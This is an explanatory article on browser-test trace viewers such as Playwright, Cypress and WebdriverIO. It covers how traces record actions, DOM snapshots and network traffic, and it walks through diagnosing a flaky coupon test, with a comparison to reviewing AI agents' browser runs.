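# Browser-test trace viewers as a model for reviewing AI agents' runs

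## What an action-indexed trace is

A browser-test trace viewer lets a software engineer review an automated browser session one action at a time. The engineer picks an action from a list, such as a click or a page load, and the viewer shows the page just before and just after it, along with the network traffic and error messages from that moment. Web developers use these viewers mostly to find out why a test failed on an unattended machine. People who review the work of language-model agents, AI systems that operate a browser on their own, have a similar job because they start with a finished run and a doubtful result and have to find where the run went wrong.

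### A test with six actions

Take an invented online shop that sells a coffee set for $50.00. The coupon SAVE10 takes 10% off the price and the coupon SAVE20 takes off 20%. The shop's developers want to be sure that SAVE20 works, so they write a test, a short program that operates a real browser the way a customer would and then checks the outcome. Driving a browser from code like this goes by the name of browser automation. With Playwright, Microsoft's library for the purpose, the test could look like this in Python:

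```python
page.goto("/")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Add coffee set").click()
page.get_by_role("link", name="Basket").click()
page.get_by_label("Coupon code").fill("SAVE20")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Apply").click()
expect(page.get_by_test_id("total")).to_have_text("$40.00")
```

The browser holds the page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), which includes the coupon field, the Apply button and the total. The rule a script uses to find one of these elements is called a locator. The locator in the fifth line amounts to "the button whose name is Apply". According to Playwright's *Release notes*, a locator captures how to find an element and doesn't point to one particular copy of it, so it still works if the page redraws the button.

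The last line is an assertion, a check that fails the test when it does not hold. The page may keep showing $50.00 until the shop's server responds, so an assertion that checked the total only once, right after the click, would read the old total on some runs and the new one on others. That would make the test flaky. Cypress' *Open Mode*, a guide to another widely used testing tool, uses the word for a test that can both pass and fail across retries without any change to the code. Playwright's assertion avoids this problem by reading the total repeatedly until it matches or a time limit runs out.

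Teams leave such tests to continuous integration (CI), a service that runs them on a remote machine whenever someone changes the code, so nobody watches every run. If the coupon test fails there overnight, the engineer who investigates in the morning has only what that machine saved.

### The action as the index

The smallest useful record of a failed test is the error message, here something like "expected $40.00, received $50.00". Several problems could produce that message. The coupon field could have been empty, the click could have missed the button, or the server could have rejected the code. WebdriverIO's *This WebDriver Went Tracing* (2026), an announcement from another browser-automation project, describes what usually happens next, which is that the engineer runs the test locally six times in the hope of seeing the failure again. A video would show an empty coupon field, but it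 wouldn't show the server's reply because it records only pixels. Cypress' documentation page *Test Replay* describes similar limits in screenshots, videos and stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error). Engineers had to reproduce the failure on their own machines, and differences in environment or network sometimes made that impossible.

A trace is the stored record of one automated run, organised by action, and it usually takes the form of a zip file or an upload to the tool's own servers. An action is one operation on the browser that the viewer lists as a row. The coupon test gives six rows. Going by the guide Playwright's *Trace viewer*, an engineer who selects the fifth row can read the following:

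| Panel | What it holds for the click on Apply |
|---|---|
| Before | The basket, with SAVE20 in the coupon field and a total of $50.00 |
| Action | The page at the moment of the click, with the button and the exact click position highlighted |
| After | The page just after the click |
| Log | Playwright's own preparations, such as scrolling the button into view and waiting until it was visible, enabled and stable |
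| Network | The request that carried SAVE20 to the server, and the server's response |
| Console | Messages from the page's code and from the test |
| Source | The fifth line of the test |

The network and console panels first show the traffic and messages from the whole run. Double-clicking an action's row narrows them to what happened during that action.

The page views in the first three rows of the table are DOM snapshots, stored copies of the page's structure and styling that the viewer can redraw. They look like screenshots, but in Cypress, for instance, an engineer can pin one and inspect its elements with the browser's developer tools, as on a live page.

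An engineer could collect most of this without a trace viewer by saving a video, a network log and a console log and matching them by timestamp. The viewer adds an index that organizes everything by the actions the engineer wrote in the test, so it takes one click to see what happened when the test clicked Apply.

The list of rows is useful even on its own. Vitest, a testing tool for JavaScript, prints it in the terminal under a failed test's error message, with each row's locator, start time, duration and line of code. In the sample output in Vitest's *Trace View* guide, a test clicks "Sign in" and then waits for a heading to read "Welcome". The click took 18 milliseconds, and the check failed after 1,003. So the page had a full second to change its heading, but the heading still read "Sign in".

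Tools differ in which events get a row. Cypress lists every command, including those that only find an element, and adds grey, unnumbered rows for events such as page loads and network requests. Vitest lists interactions and assertions, plus any named markers the test's author has added. WebdriverIO is the most selective. It lists navigation, clicks, typing and other user actions, and omits commands that only search, wait or read. The coupon test fails at its sixth action, but that action only reads the total, so it would probably not appear in a WebdriverIO timeline.

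### Three things called "replay"

Nearly all of these tools offer some kind of "replay", and the word covers three quite different operations.

Replay often means viewing a stored trace without executing anything. Playwright Trace Viewer works this way. So does Cypress' command log, the list of rows beside the page, when an engineer goes back over a test that has just run. Cypress' Test Replay is also a way of viewing, despite its name. If a test applied a coupon, selecting the Apply row in its trace doesn't send the coupon to the shop again. If the stored page shows a total of $50.00, it will still show $50.00 next year, even if the shop has closed by then.

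Re-execution means carrying out recorded actions again on a live page, as the Recorder panel does in Chrome DevTools, Chrome's built-in developer tools. Emelianova demonstrates it on a coffee-ordering page in *Record, replay, and measure user flows*. The user records a checkout once, presses Replay, and watches the browser fill the cart and submit the payment form. The Recorder stores the steps but no before-and-after snapshots, so it can't show the page as it was during an earlier run. If the coupon test failed yesterday and the shop has since raised the price of the set to $60.00, re-execution with a working coupon would end at $48.00. That total would reflect the current price and wouldn't explain why the test failed.

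In recorded-response replay, a program runs again but receives stored responses instead of contacting outside systems. Playwright has offered a limited form of this, called "Network Replay", since version 1.23. It saves a browser's network traffic to a file and serves matching responses from that file in later tests. The coupon test would still click Apply in a real browser, but it would receive the response the server gave during the recording. For an agent, the stored responses must include those from the language model, the browser and any other tools.

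The different senses of "replay" are easy to confuse, and the WebdriverIO announcement uses two of them. It first describes how engineers can "replay the whole run after the fact", which means viewing it. Near the end, it describes future traces as "replayable against tomorrow's build", which means executing the run again, a feature the project had only planned.

### How the tools developed

Cypress had the basic idea early. *Cypress is now public beta* (Mann, 2017) dates the project's first commit to 5 June 2014, and the Cypress changelog shows that by April 2015 an engineer could hover over a command and see the page revert to an earlier state. From July 2015, hovering also restored the window size and web address. Cypress became open source on 10 October 2017. A day later, after five minutes with the demo, the developer and blogger Simon Willison singled out this "time travel" as the impressive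 part (Willison, 2017, *11th October 2017*).

It helped engineers who were watching a run, but not those reading about a failure the next morning. In November 2016, Cypress started recording video of headless runs, which have no visible browser window and are the normal kind in CI. A release five days later stopped taking snapshots in headless runs to speed them up, so unwatched runs left a video but no page snapshots to inspect.

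Playwright introduced traces in version 1.12, in 2021, so that engineers could review a run after the script had finished. The first traces recorded the browser's network traffic and the page before and after each action. The next version added parameters, return values and console output. Version 1.17 put the viewer on the web, where it reads the trace in the engineer's browser without uploading any data.

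The Recorder came from a different line of work, closer to performance measurement than to studying failures. It appeared in Chrome 97 in January 2022. *What's new in Chrome 97 (Features + DevTools)* (Bramus, 2022) notes that it had been experimental since Chromium 89. The release note, Chrome for Developers' *Preview feature*, presented it as a way to record, replay and measure what users do on a site. Emelianova's tutorial still labels it a preview.

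Cypress then brought its own time travel to CI with Test Replay, the main new feature in the release notes for Cypress' *13.0.0* (2023), dated 28 August 2023. Engineers could now step through a CI run in the same command log they used locally, with the DOM, network events and console output of the original run. Cypress (2023) also announced that it had turned video recording off by default because Test Replay had replaced it for debugging.

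Two more projects followed in 2026. WebdriverIO released its trace mode on 18 June, using a format compatible with Playwright's so that existing viewers could open the files. Vitest 4, released in October 2025, could already produce Playwright traces, but engineers had to open them in Playwright's viewer (VoidZero, *Announcing Vitest 4*). Vitest 5, released on 3 September 2026, added a built-in Trace View that works without Playwright (Vitest, 2026). By default, it records only the tests that fail and keeps a single snapshot from the moment of failure. Engineers who want to see the page at every row have to change that setting.

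WebdriverIO's trace format first shipped earlier in 2026 in a package that lets AI models drive a browser, where it recorded every session. Ordinary tests could use it only later. AI models now also read test traces. WebdriverIO writes a plain-text transcript of each run that an engineer can give to a language model, and Cypress has a beta command that lets an AI coding assistant read a failed test's command log and inspect the page as it was when a given command ran.

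### An agent in the same shop

An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a page, chooses an action and receives the result. Suppose someone asks an agent to put the coffee set in the basket and apply the best coupon. The harness, which is the software around the model, first gives the model an observation of the page. This is often an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page's roles, names and values, in which the coupon field might appear as a text box named "Coupon code" with the reference e2. The observation is exactly what the harness gave the model, which may be less than the page showed. The model writes out some reasoning and then names an action, such as typing SAVE20 into e2. The harness carries out the action in the browser, records it and returns a new observation. Each round of observation, stated reasoning and action is a step, and the run continues until the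 model declares the task finished or the harness stops it.

The developers fixed the test's six actions in advance, so every run attempts them in the same order. The agent starts with only the task, and since a model can respond differently to the same input, two runs of one task can produce different actions. One run might apply SAVE20 immediately, while another might try SAVE10, see the total drop to $45.00, and then replace it with the better code. Row five of one trace may therefore match nothing in the other, and neither trace has lines of test code for a viewer to highlight. The nearest equivalent is the model's input at each step, together with the reasons it gave.

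## Recording a browser test

A trace viewer can show only what a recorder saved while the test ran. The coupon test's fifth action, the click on Apply, is a useful example because a click produces almost every kind of entry in a Playwright trace.

### One click in the trace file

A Playwright trace is a zip archive with a file of events, a file of network traffic, and a folder of resources such as stylesheets and images. The manual for a Rust library that reads these archives, playwright-rs' *Crate playwright_rs_trace*, covers version 8 of the format, which Playwright 1.59 produces. Each line of the event file is a complete record in JSON, a common text format for data, so a program can start reading a long trace without loading all of it. The first line describes the whole session, including the browser's name and the format version.

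The click on Apply then adds lines like these. The example uses invented values and leaves out most fields:

```
{"type":"before","callId":"call@5","startTime":2104,"class":"Frame","method":"click","beforeSnapshot":"before@call@5"}
{"type":"frame-snapshot","snapshot":{"snapshotName":"before@call@5","html":[...]}}
{"type":"log","callId":"call@5","message":"scrolling into view if needed"}
{"type":"input","callId":"call@5","point":{"x":412,"y":318},"inputSnapshot":"input@call@5"}
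{"type":"frame-snapshot","snapshot":{"snapshotName":"input@call@5","html":[...]}}
{"type":"log","callId":"call@5","message":"performing click action"}
{"type":"after","callId":"call@5","endTime":2163,"afterSnapshot":"after@call@5"}
{"type":"frame-snapshot","snapshot":{"snapshotName":"after@call@5","html":[...]}}
```

Playwright writes the `before` record when the action starts and takes a first snapshot of the page. It adds log lines while finding the button and waiting for it to be ready. Just before clicking, Playwright writes the `input` record and takes a second snapshot. In this example, the `input` record contains a point 412 pixels from the left edge and 318 from the top, where the viewer later draws its red dot. The `after` record contains the finishing time, plus an error if the action failed, and Playwright takes a third snapshot to go with it. All of these records share the identifier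 `call@5`, so a viewer can group them into one row.

Playwright takes the "After" snapshot when its click command finishes, 59 milliseconds from the start, and the shop may not have applied the coupon by then. If the shop's server takes 300 milliseconds to respond, this third snapshot still shows $50.00 even in a run that passes, and $40.00 first appears in the snapshots of the sixth action.

Some actions lack one of the three snapshots. Loading a page, for instance, involves no mouse position, so it has no `input` record. In the source code at Playwright's *chore: show snapshot for test.step*, the viewer fills such gaps with a neighbouring snapshot. If there is no input snapshot, the Action tab shows the one from after the action, and if that is missing too, the viewer can use the one from before. An engineer who sees no difference between Before and After may therefore be looking at the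 same snapshot twice.

A viewer could not use an action's end record without its start record. Pavel Feldman's *fix(trace): do not allow after w/o before* (2023) prevented this by having the recorder keep a list of the actions it has started. By default, Playwright packs everything into the archive when tracing stops. An option added in version 1.59, described on Playwright's *Tracing* reference page, writes the files as the actions happen, so an engineer can open the trace while the test is still running.

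The network file has one entry for each request and its response, in much the same form as an HTTP Archive (HAR), a common format for recorded web traffic. A redirect gets its own entry. The entries aren't linked to actions. playwright-rs treats them as a separate stream, which a program has to sort by time to merge with the actions, and Playwright's viewer also uses an action's time range to select its requests. If the shop's page checks stock levels every few seconds, one of those checks could appear under the click on Apply even though the click didn't cause it.

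The resources folder holds the larger pieces, such as the body of a response. Playwright names each file after its SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code calculated from the file's content. Files with the same content get the same name, so if the front page and the basket use the same stylesheet, the trace stores it once and refers to it by name. If the shop changes the stylesheet halfway through the test, the new version gets a new name, and the earlier snapshots can still use the old one.

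The folder also holds the screencast frames, JPEG images of the page that the viewer shows as a film strip above the timeline. The code in Feldman's change specified a size of 800 by 600 pixels. Frames of that size are good for finding when something changed, but small text in them can be hard to read.

### Copying a page and drawing it again

To capture the page as it was at the click, Playwright runs a script inside the page that walks through the DOM and records each element with its attributes and contents. Saving the HTML file that the server sent wouldn't be enough, because scripts may have changed the page since it loaded.

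Even the DOM's markup leaves some things out. When a customer types SAVE20 into the coupon field, the browser remembers the text as the field's current value, but the markup stays the same. A plain copy would show an empty field. The recorder therefore adds attributes of its own for form values, scroll positions and similar state. In simplified form, the basket might look like this:

```
["DIV", {},
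  ["INPUT", {"__playwright_value_": "SAVE20"}],
  ["BUTTON", {}, "Apply"],
  ["P", {}, "$50.00"]]
```

A real shop page can have thousands of elements, and most of them don't change between one snapshot and the next. The recorder replaces each unchanged part with a pair of numbers. If the total drops to $40.00 before the next snapshot, that snapshot can be as short as this:

```
["DIV", {}, [[1, 0]], [[1, 2]], ["P", {}, "$40.00"]]
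```

The first number in a pair is how many snapshots to go back, and the second is the number of the part to reuse from that snapshot. The parts are numbered from zero. Part 0 is the coupon field, part 1 is the word "Apply" and part 2 is the button around it, so `[[1, 2]]` means the button as it was one snapshot ago. Microsoft's tests for the snapshot code include a page that doesn't change between two snapshots, and its whole second snapshot is `[[1, 13]]`.

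Styles need extra care because a script can change a style rule in the browser's memory without changing the stylesheet file. One of the same tests loads a page with a red button, turns the button blue in this way, and checks that the second snapshot has the blue rule. When the rule comes from a separate file, the recorder saves the altered stylesheet as a new resource, which the viewer uses instead of the downloaded file.

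To redraw the page, the viewer follows the number pairs back to the earlier snapshots and writes out ordinary HTML, using stylesheets and images from the trace's own resources. A short script, found in the viewer code of Playwright's *fix(electron): better support for custom schemas*, then restores the scroll positions and form values. The viewer also disables links so that clicking one doesn't take the engineer away from the snapshot. An iframe, a page embedded in another page that shops often use for the card form, has its own snapshot, and the outer page holds a pointer to it.

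All this copying takes time while the test is running, and the project has sometimes given up accuracy to make it faster. Playwright used to store the scroll position of every scrolled element, but version 100 of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, made those positions very slow to read. In response, Gozman (2022), in *fix(tracing): workaround chromium scrollTop slowness*, limited the recorder to the elements that contain the action's target. The target would still appear in the right place, but a scrolled list elsewhere on the page would be shown from its top. Gozman judged this good enough for inspecting the action. The recorder code in Socket's *playwright-core*, a comparison of two published versions, shows that the limit had been removed by November 2024.

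### Where a snapshot and the screen differ

Playwright's developers describe DOM snapshots as best-effort. In a code change that the project accepted in September 2024 (pull request 32248 in the microsoft/playwright repository), Simon Knott explained that "we can't guarantee them to be exactly what the browser showed". The example was the canvas, an area of the page that a script paints pixel by pixel, often for a chart or map. The DOM contains only the canvas element and its size, so a copy of the DOM has an empty box where the user saw a chart.

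Knott's change added a setting that showed a screenshot in place of the snapshot. With it on, the engineer could check what had been on the screen but couldn't scroll, inspect elements or pick a locator. The project hid the setting within three weeks and removed its code in October 2024. Around the same time, it found a narrower fix, in which the viewer cuts the canvas area out of a screenshot and pastes it into the redrawn page, so the recorder now stores each canvas's position. Full screenshots returned in version 1.63, where Playwright can save one for every action, together with an accessibility snapshot.

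Like canvases, open pop-up panels and dialogs depend on state that the markup doesn't hold. Playwright began to preserve open pop-up panels in November 2024. It added dialogs in March 2025 with *fix(trace viewer): preserve dialog.showModal() elements*. Iframes can also appear incorrectly in snapshots. Comments in Microsoft's tests describe the marking of iframes as "racy", meaning that the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Those tests take snapshots 250 milliseconds apart until the iframe appears correctly.

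If a page reloads before its stylesheet has finished downloading, the trace contains two responses for the same address, one of them cut short. Playwright's *fix(trace viewer): prefer latest resource with the same url* made the viewer choose the later one, on the grounds that the browser most likely used it. The rule is sensible, but the viewer may still show different styles from the ones the user saw.

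Errors can also affect a whole page. A GitHub user reported that in version 1.59.1, an app was displayed incorrectly in the snapshots in all three tabs, while the film strip above them looked right. The user said this made it hard to review the actual problem.

A screenshot is safer for questions about appearance, such as whether a cookie banner covered the Apply button or whether the page showed a "coupon expired" notice that the shop draws on a canvas. A DOM snapshot is better for checking what the page contained, including text below the visible area and the name of a button. If the two disagree about how the page looked, the screenshot is more reliable, because the browser made it from the pixels it was displaying, while the viewer assembled the snapshot afterwards from parts.

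### Recording the changes

Playwright copies the page at chosen moments. Cypress says that Test Replay captures DOM mutations, among other things. A mutation is a single change to the page, such as a new element or different text. A viewer that has the starting page and every later change can rebuild the page as it was at any moment, including between two actions. WebdriverIO's *Trace Player* describes a viewer that works this way. The viewer applies the recorded mutations and form values up to the time of the selected action, so even a row with no screenshot can show the actual state of the page.

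Suppose the shop shows "Code expired" for a third of a second after the click. If Playwright takes no snapshot during that time, the message can appear only in the film strip. In Test Replay, the engineer can drag the playhead slowly along the timeline until the message appears. But each view in Test Replay depends on every change before it, so one change that the recorder misses can make later views wrong.

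Test Replay records only Chromium-based browsers, so tests in Firefox or Safari's engine leave no replay at all. Cypress' documentation also lists types of data that the recorder leaves out. In the coupon test, the main ones could matter like this:

| What Test Replay leaves out | What an engineer might miss |
|---|---|
| WebSockets and server-sent events, two ways for a server to send messages over an open connection | The message that delivered a new total to the page |
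| Cookies | The code by which the server recognises this customer's basket |
| Browser storage (`localStorage` and `sessionStorage`) | A coupon that the page had remembered from earlier |
| Video and audio elements | A product film that was playing in the basket |
| Traffic from `cy.request()`, a command that contacts a server directly from the test | A request that filled the basket before the page opened |

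The replay may still show the effects of events that the recording leaves out. If a WebSocket message changes the total to $45.00, the replay shows $45.00 because the DOM changed. But the recording doesn't include the message, so the engineer can't tell whether the server sent the wrong number or the page calculated it wrongly. Playwright had the same gap until version 1.61, when its traces began to include WebSocket requests.

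Cypress records canvases but warns that large or numerous ones can slow tests down. Teams can turn canvas recording off.

Vitest's built-in Trace View stores less. It keeps the DOM, form values, scroll positions and style rules, but iframes appear empty, and canvases appear blank unless the engineer turns on an option to save their pixels. It also has no folder of resources, so images load from their original addresses when someone opens the trace, unless another option has saved their pixels. If the shop has since put a different photo of the coffee set at the same address, a trace from last month will show the new photo. Background images and fonts also load from their original addresses, and neither option saves them.

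### Deciding what gets a row

Somebody has to decide which operations get a row in the viewer, since the browser doesn't specify this and a single line of test code can set off several commands. To type SAVE20, for example, a tool may look for the field, clear it and then enter the text, which could be shown as one row or three.

WebdriverIO's developers made this decision with an allow-list, a table of the commands that may produce a row. The list leaves out element lookups and the command that automatically clears a field before typing. WebdriverIO's *Trace Mode* explains that these commands aren't things a user would mean to do and would only clutter the timeline. Typing the code in the coupon test therefore produces one row.

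The current guide adds explicit waits, reads of an element's text, and assertions to the list in the June 2026 announcement. The coupon test's failed check of the total therefore now gets a red row with the expected value and a snapshot. This seems clearly better than leaving the check out, since engineers usually look for the failed check first.

Waits are the hardest case. Suppose the test reads the total ten times while waiting for it to change. Ten rows would be tedious to scroll through, but a single row would hide what the test was reading. WebdriverIO shows one row for the wait and nests the commands inside it, with one line for each different command however often it ran, so the ten reads become one line. The viewer keeps these lines collapsed unless the wait fails or the engineer selects it.

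Errors inside a wait also need a rule. If the total isn't on the page for the first two reads, those reads fail, which is normal, and the wait continues. WebdriverIO shows these failed reads in a neutral colour and leaves them out of its list of errors if the wait later succeeds. If the wait times out, the errors stay, because the last failed read explains the timeout.

The trace also depends on what the recorder can capture. WebdriverIO offers the same trace mode for Nightwatch, another testing tool, but Nightwatch checks for elements over its own connection, which the recorder can't access. A Nightwatch wait for an element therefore appears as a row with nothing inside it, even though Nightwatch did check for the element.

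Playwright made a similar choice in September 2024, when it stopped recording the calls a test uses to intercept network requests, because the network panel already showed them. What a trace includes also depends on how someone starts the recording. In Playwright's JavaScript version, a trace started through the test runner's settings includes assertions, but one started by calling the tracing library directly doesn't, according to the Tracing reference. A JavaScript version of the coupon test recorded that way would be missing the sixth row, which shows the failure.

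WebdriverIO also thins out its images. By default, it records a continuous film strip alongside the picture for each action, then keeps only frames that are at least 100 milliseconds apart. Identical frames share one file, named by its hash as in Playwright, so ten seconds of waiting on a still page take up very little space. A message that appears for 60 milliseconds could fall between two frames, though the list of mutations may still include it.

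### Choosing which traces to keep

Most tests pass, and nobody looks at the traces of most passing tests. Teams therefore choose a retention policy, a rule for which traces to record and which to keep. Recording a trace slows the test and keeping it takes up storage, and a policy that reduces one of these problems may not reduce the other.

Playwright's guide advises against tracing every test because it is "performance heavy", though it gives no figure for the slowdown. Keeping only the traces of failed tests doesn't avoid the slowdown, because Playwright still has to record every test and then delete the traces of those that pass. For CI, the guide recommends recording only the first retry after a failure, so tests that pass the first time run without tracing.

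For storage, TestDino's *Playwright Trace Configurator*, an online calculator from a company that sells test-reporting software, gives a rough idea. It assumes 520 KB per trace, of which 315 KB is snapshots and 180 KB is screenshots. These are the vendor's estimates and not measurements. The sizes in this table are for a run of 200 tests in which ten fail, with two retries for each failure in the fourth row:

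| Policy | What the machine records | Estimated storage | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | All tests | 102 MB | Nothing, but all tests run more slowly |
| First retry | Only the second attempt at a failed test | 5.1 MB | The original failure |
| Failures only | All tests | 5.1 MB | Passing runs to compare with the failure |
| Failures with their retries | All tests and all retries | 15 MB | Traces of tests that passed the first time |

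The first-retry policy uses few resources, but it can miss the failure the engineer wants to see. If the coupon test fails because the server was slow for a moment, the retry may pass, and the only trace will show a successful run. A retry can also fail for a different reason than the first attempt. If each customer may use SAVE20 only once, the first attempt may have used it up, and the trace of the second would show the server rejecting a code it had accepted a minute earlier.

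Two newer options in Playwright deal with this. Since version 1.43, Playwright can record only the first attempt at each test and keep the trace if that attempt fails. This preserves the original failure, but Playwright again has to record every test. Version 1.59 added the policy in the table's last row, which the release notes recommend for comparing passing and failing traces of the same flaky test. In the slow-server example, the engineer would have traces of both attempts and could see that the response arrived too late in the first. For flaky tests, this looks like the best policy if the team can accept the recording time. By TestDino's estimate, it needs about a seventh of the storage that keeping every trace would.

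The same policy name can mean different things in different tools. In WebdriverIO, "failures only" depends on the test's final attempt, so if the coupon test fails once and then passes, WebdriverIO keeps no trace of it. This avoids storing traces of tests that eventually passed, but a team looking for flaky tests would lose the evidence it needs. By default, WebdriverIO keeps every trace, and it also keeps the trace when it can't determine whether a test passed.

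By default, Vitest keeps one snapshot per failed test, which saves space in each trace. For the coupon test, that snapshot would show SAVE20 in the field and a total of $50.00, but not whether the total had briefly dropped to $40.00 and gone back up.

In a sample output in Cypress' documentation, one Test Replay is 298 kB and takes 633 milliseconds to upload. This is only one example, and a long test on a complicated page could produce far more data. Cypress says that recording a replay adds about as much overhead as recording a video, since the work of capturing the page replaces the work of compressing images. Test Replay also saves some time because Cypress doesn't draw its command log during an unwatched run, since it can rebuild the log later from the stored data.

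## Diagnosing a failed test from its trace

Suppose the coupon test fails overnight with the message "expected $40.00, received $50.00", and the team has kept the trace. The cause could be a missed click, a rejected coupon, or a crash in the page's script before it updated the total. In this example, the cause is a slow server. It takes 5.6 seconds to respond to the click on Apply, but the check on the total times out after 5.0 seconds.

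### From the failed check to the cause

The engineer starts at the failed check. Playwright's viewer marks the time of the error with a red line on the timeline and shows the error message in an Errors tab. Here the line leads to row six, where Playwright kept reading the total for five seconds, its default time limit for an assertion.

Many developers don't start from the error when they debug. In *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior*, Wang and LaToza (2025) watched 20 developers look for bugs in a web application. Each developer had one bug that produced an error message, and only eight began by looking for the code behind the message. Those eight reached the key function in a median of 1.8 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the others. The developers chose their own approach, so the faster group may simply have been more skilled.

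Next, the engineer compares the snapshots around the failure. The Before and After views of row six both show SAVE20 in the coupon field and a total of $50.00, with no message about an invalid code. The Action view of row five shows the red dot on the Apply button.

Sometimes the page is already wrong by this point, for example because the basket holds two coffee sets. The engineer then goes back through the rows to find the one where the Before view is right and the After view is wrong. Cypress' *Cloud CLI*, the manual for a command-line tool, describes the same method for a cart total that an earlier command silently broke. The engineer compares the total just before a suspect command with the total just after it.

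The network and console panels come next, and the engineer has to choose the right period. Double-clicking row six isn't enough here, because that leaves only the requests the page made during the check, and the page sent the coupon during the click. Dragging across the timeline from the start of row five to the end of the recording gives a range that includes both. These are the main events in it, in seconds from the start of the test:

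```
2.10   The click on Apply starts
2.15   The page sends SAVE20 to the server
2.16   The click finishes and the check on the total starts
7.16   The check gives up, with $50.00 on the page
7.75   The server's response arrives, with a total of $40.00
```

The response has status 200, which means success, and the console has no errors. The developers' cleanup code happens to keep the browser open for another second after a failure, so the recording includes the late response. The last frame of the film strip shows the total at $40.00. If the browser had closed at 7.16 seconds, the engineer might have found only a request with no response.

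Meanwhile, the action log for row five shows that Playwright found the Apply button ready almost at once and clicked it. The log for row six shows that it found the total on every read and got $50.00 each time.

The engineer then checks the expected value in the source line. It is correct, since 20% off $50.00 is $40.00. The line sets no time limit, so Playwright used the default.

These findings are enough to rule out the other explanations:

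| Explanation | Where to look | What the engineer would see if it were true | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test clicked the wrong element | Action view, Network | The red dot somewhere else, and probably no coupon request | The dot on Apply, and a request with SAVE20 |
| The test read the wrong element | Log, After view | No match, or text from another part of the page | $50.00, read from the basket total |
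| The server rejected the coupon | Network | An error status, or a response that refuses the code | Status 200 and a total of $40.00 |
| The page's script crashed | Console, film strip | An error message, or a total that stays at $50.00 after the response | No errors, and a total that changes when the response arrives |

Status 200 is weak evidence by itself, because a shop can send it with a message such as "code expired". The engineer should also read the response body. An empty console doesn't prove much either, because a script can catch its own error and print nothing. The late change to $40.00 is better evidence, since it shows that the script could handle the response once it arrived.

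A nearly identical error message can have a different cause. The sample data in Cypress' manual come from a checkout test in which the cart total never reached $45.00. The server responded to a cart request with status 500, a server error, 0.88 seconds after the check began. A fifth of a second later, the console showed a script error because the page had tried to read a total from a missing value. The check still ran for its full four seconds. The order of events suggests that the bad response caused the script error, so a longer time limit wouldn't have helped.

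A ten-second limit would have let the coupon test pass, but customers would still wait 5.6 seconds for their discount. Whether to change the test or the shop depends partly on how long the server normally takes, which the failing trace doesn't show.

### Comparing with a passing run

A trace of the same test passing gives the engineer something to measure against. Tests are easy to compare because both runs follow the same script. Row five is the click on Apply in both traces, so the engineer can pair the rows by position and go down the two lists until something differs:

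| Row | Passing run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the shop | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 2. Add the coffee set | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 3. Open the basket | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 4. Type SAVE20 | Less than 0.1 s | Less than 0.1 s |
| 5. Click Apply | Less than 0.1 s, with a response after 0.3 s | Less than 0.1 s, with a response after 5.6 s |
| 6. Check the total | Passes after 0.3 s, at $40.00 | Fails after 5.0 s, at $50.00 |

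The two runs match until the server responds to the click. Row five takes the same time in both, so an engineer who compared only the actions' durations would see the first difference in row six and might think the problem started there. The request's duration shows that the problem started in row five. It also suggests that the server is usually fast enough and that something slowed it down this time.

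For a flaky test, Cypress' manual recommends fetching the failed and passing attempts and looking for a slower command, a late request or a different value. Some differences are harmless, since session codes and timestamps change on every run and background requests may arrive in a different order. A second passing trace helps identify these, because anything that differs between two passing runs is less likely to have caused the failure.

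Developers seem to make such comparisons without prompting. In Wang and LaToza's experiment, ten participants used a recording tool on bugs caused by invalid input. Five of them also recorded the program with valid input to compare its state in the two cases.

Engineers also compare runs to find out whether a recent code change caused a failure. Cypress's Branch Review feature puts a failing run of the changed code beside a passing run of the main version. If the test was already failing occasionally on the main version, the change probably didn't cause the failure. Cypress's guide suggests looking at the test's recent history first, since it shows whether the failure is new.

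Pairing rows by position stops working when the scripts differ. If someone adds a step that closes a cookie banner, every later row moves down by one, and the engineer has to match rows by action instead. The same happens if a test closes the banner only when it appears. Agents choose their actions as they go, so two of their runs may not line up at all.

### Reading a trace from the command line

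Coding agents, language models that read and edit a project's code, often work by typing commands in a terminal. Playwright and Cypress both now offer commands for querying a recorded run without opening the viewer. Playwright added its version in release 1.59. For the coupon test, a session could look like this, with invented and shortened output:

```
$ npx playwright trace open trace.zip
$ npx playwright trace actions --errors-only
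  6.  0:02.160  Expect "toHaveText"  5.0s  ✗
$ npx playwright trace action 6
  Expected: "$40.00"  Received: "$50.00"  Timeout: 5000ms
$ npx playwright trace requests --grep "coupon"
  POST  200  /basket/coupon  5.6s
```

Another command, `trace snapshot 6`, opens the stored page in a browser without a visible window. By default it returns an accessibility snapshot, but it can also save a screenshot or run a line of JavaScript, for example to read the exact text of the total.

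SkillsMP's *playwright-trace*, a set of instructions for agents that use these commands, ends with an eight-step example. The agent opens the trace, lists the actions, and reads the details of the one that failed. It then looks at the page, queries it for an error message, and checks for failed requests and console errors. This is close to the order an engineer would follow in the viewer, but an agent that ran only these eight steps would miss the cause of the coupon failure. The request step lists only requests with a status of 400 or higher, and the coupon request has status 200. The console step would find nothing either. To find the cause, the agent would have to list all the requests and notice that one took 5.6 seconds.

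Cypress' tool, `cy-cloud`, came out on 23 July 2026. Before that, according to Beckett (2026), in *Read your Cypress Test Replay from the terminal*, engineers had to open the replay themselves, work out what had gone wrong and explain it to their coding agent. The tool returns the data as JSON. This command fetches the failed command and the five before it, together with the network requests and console messages:

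```
cy-cloud replay timeline --testId <testId> --commands --aroundFailure 5 --network --logs
```

By default, the agent sees the last attempt. If a flaky test failed once and then passed, that attempt is the passing one, so the agent has to add `--attempt 1` to see the failure.

Version 0.4.0, which Cypress released on 16 September 2026, also made the stored page available. An agent can move the replay to the moment before or after any command and read an element's position, styles and attributes. Cypress's manual suggests giving an agent the results from before and after a suspect command and asking it to explain the difference.

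Beckett gives no figures for how often agents find the right cause this way, but an engineer can check an agent's diagnosis quickly by opening the trace at the row or request the agent names.

### Evidence that traces help engineers

Flaky tests take up enough time to make faster diagnosis worthwhile. In *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, Leinen, Elsner and colleagues studied five years of records from a commercial project with about 30 developers and a million lines of code, and found that flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of the developers' productive time. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites an industrial case study, possibly the same one, in which repairing flaky tests took 1.28% of developers' time and cost $2,250 a month.

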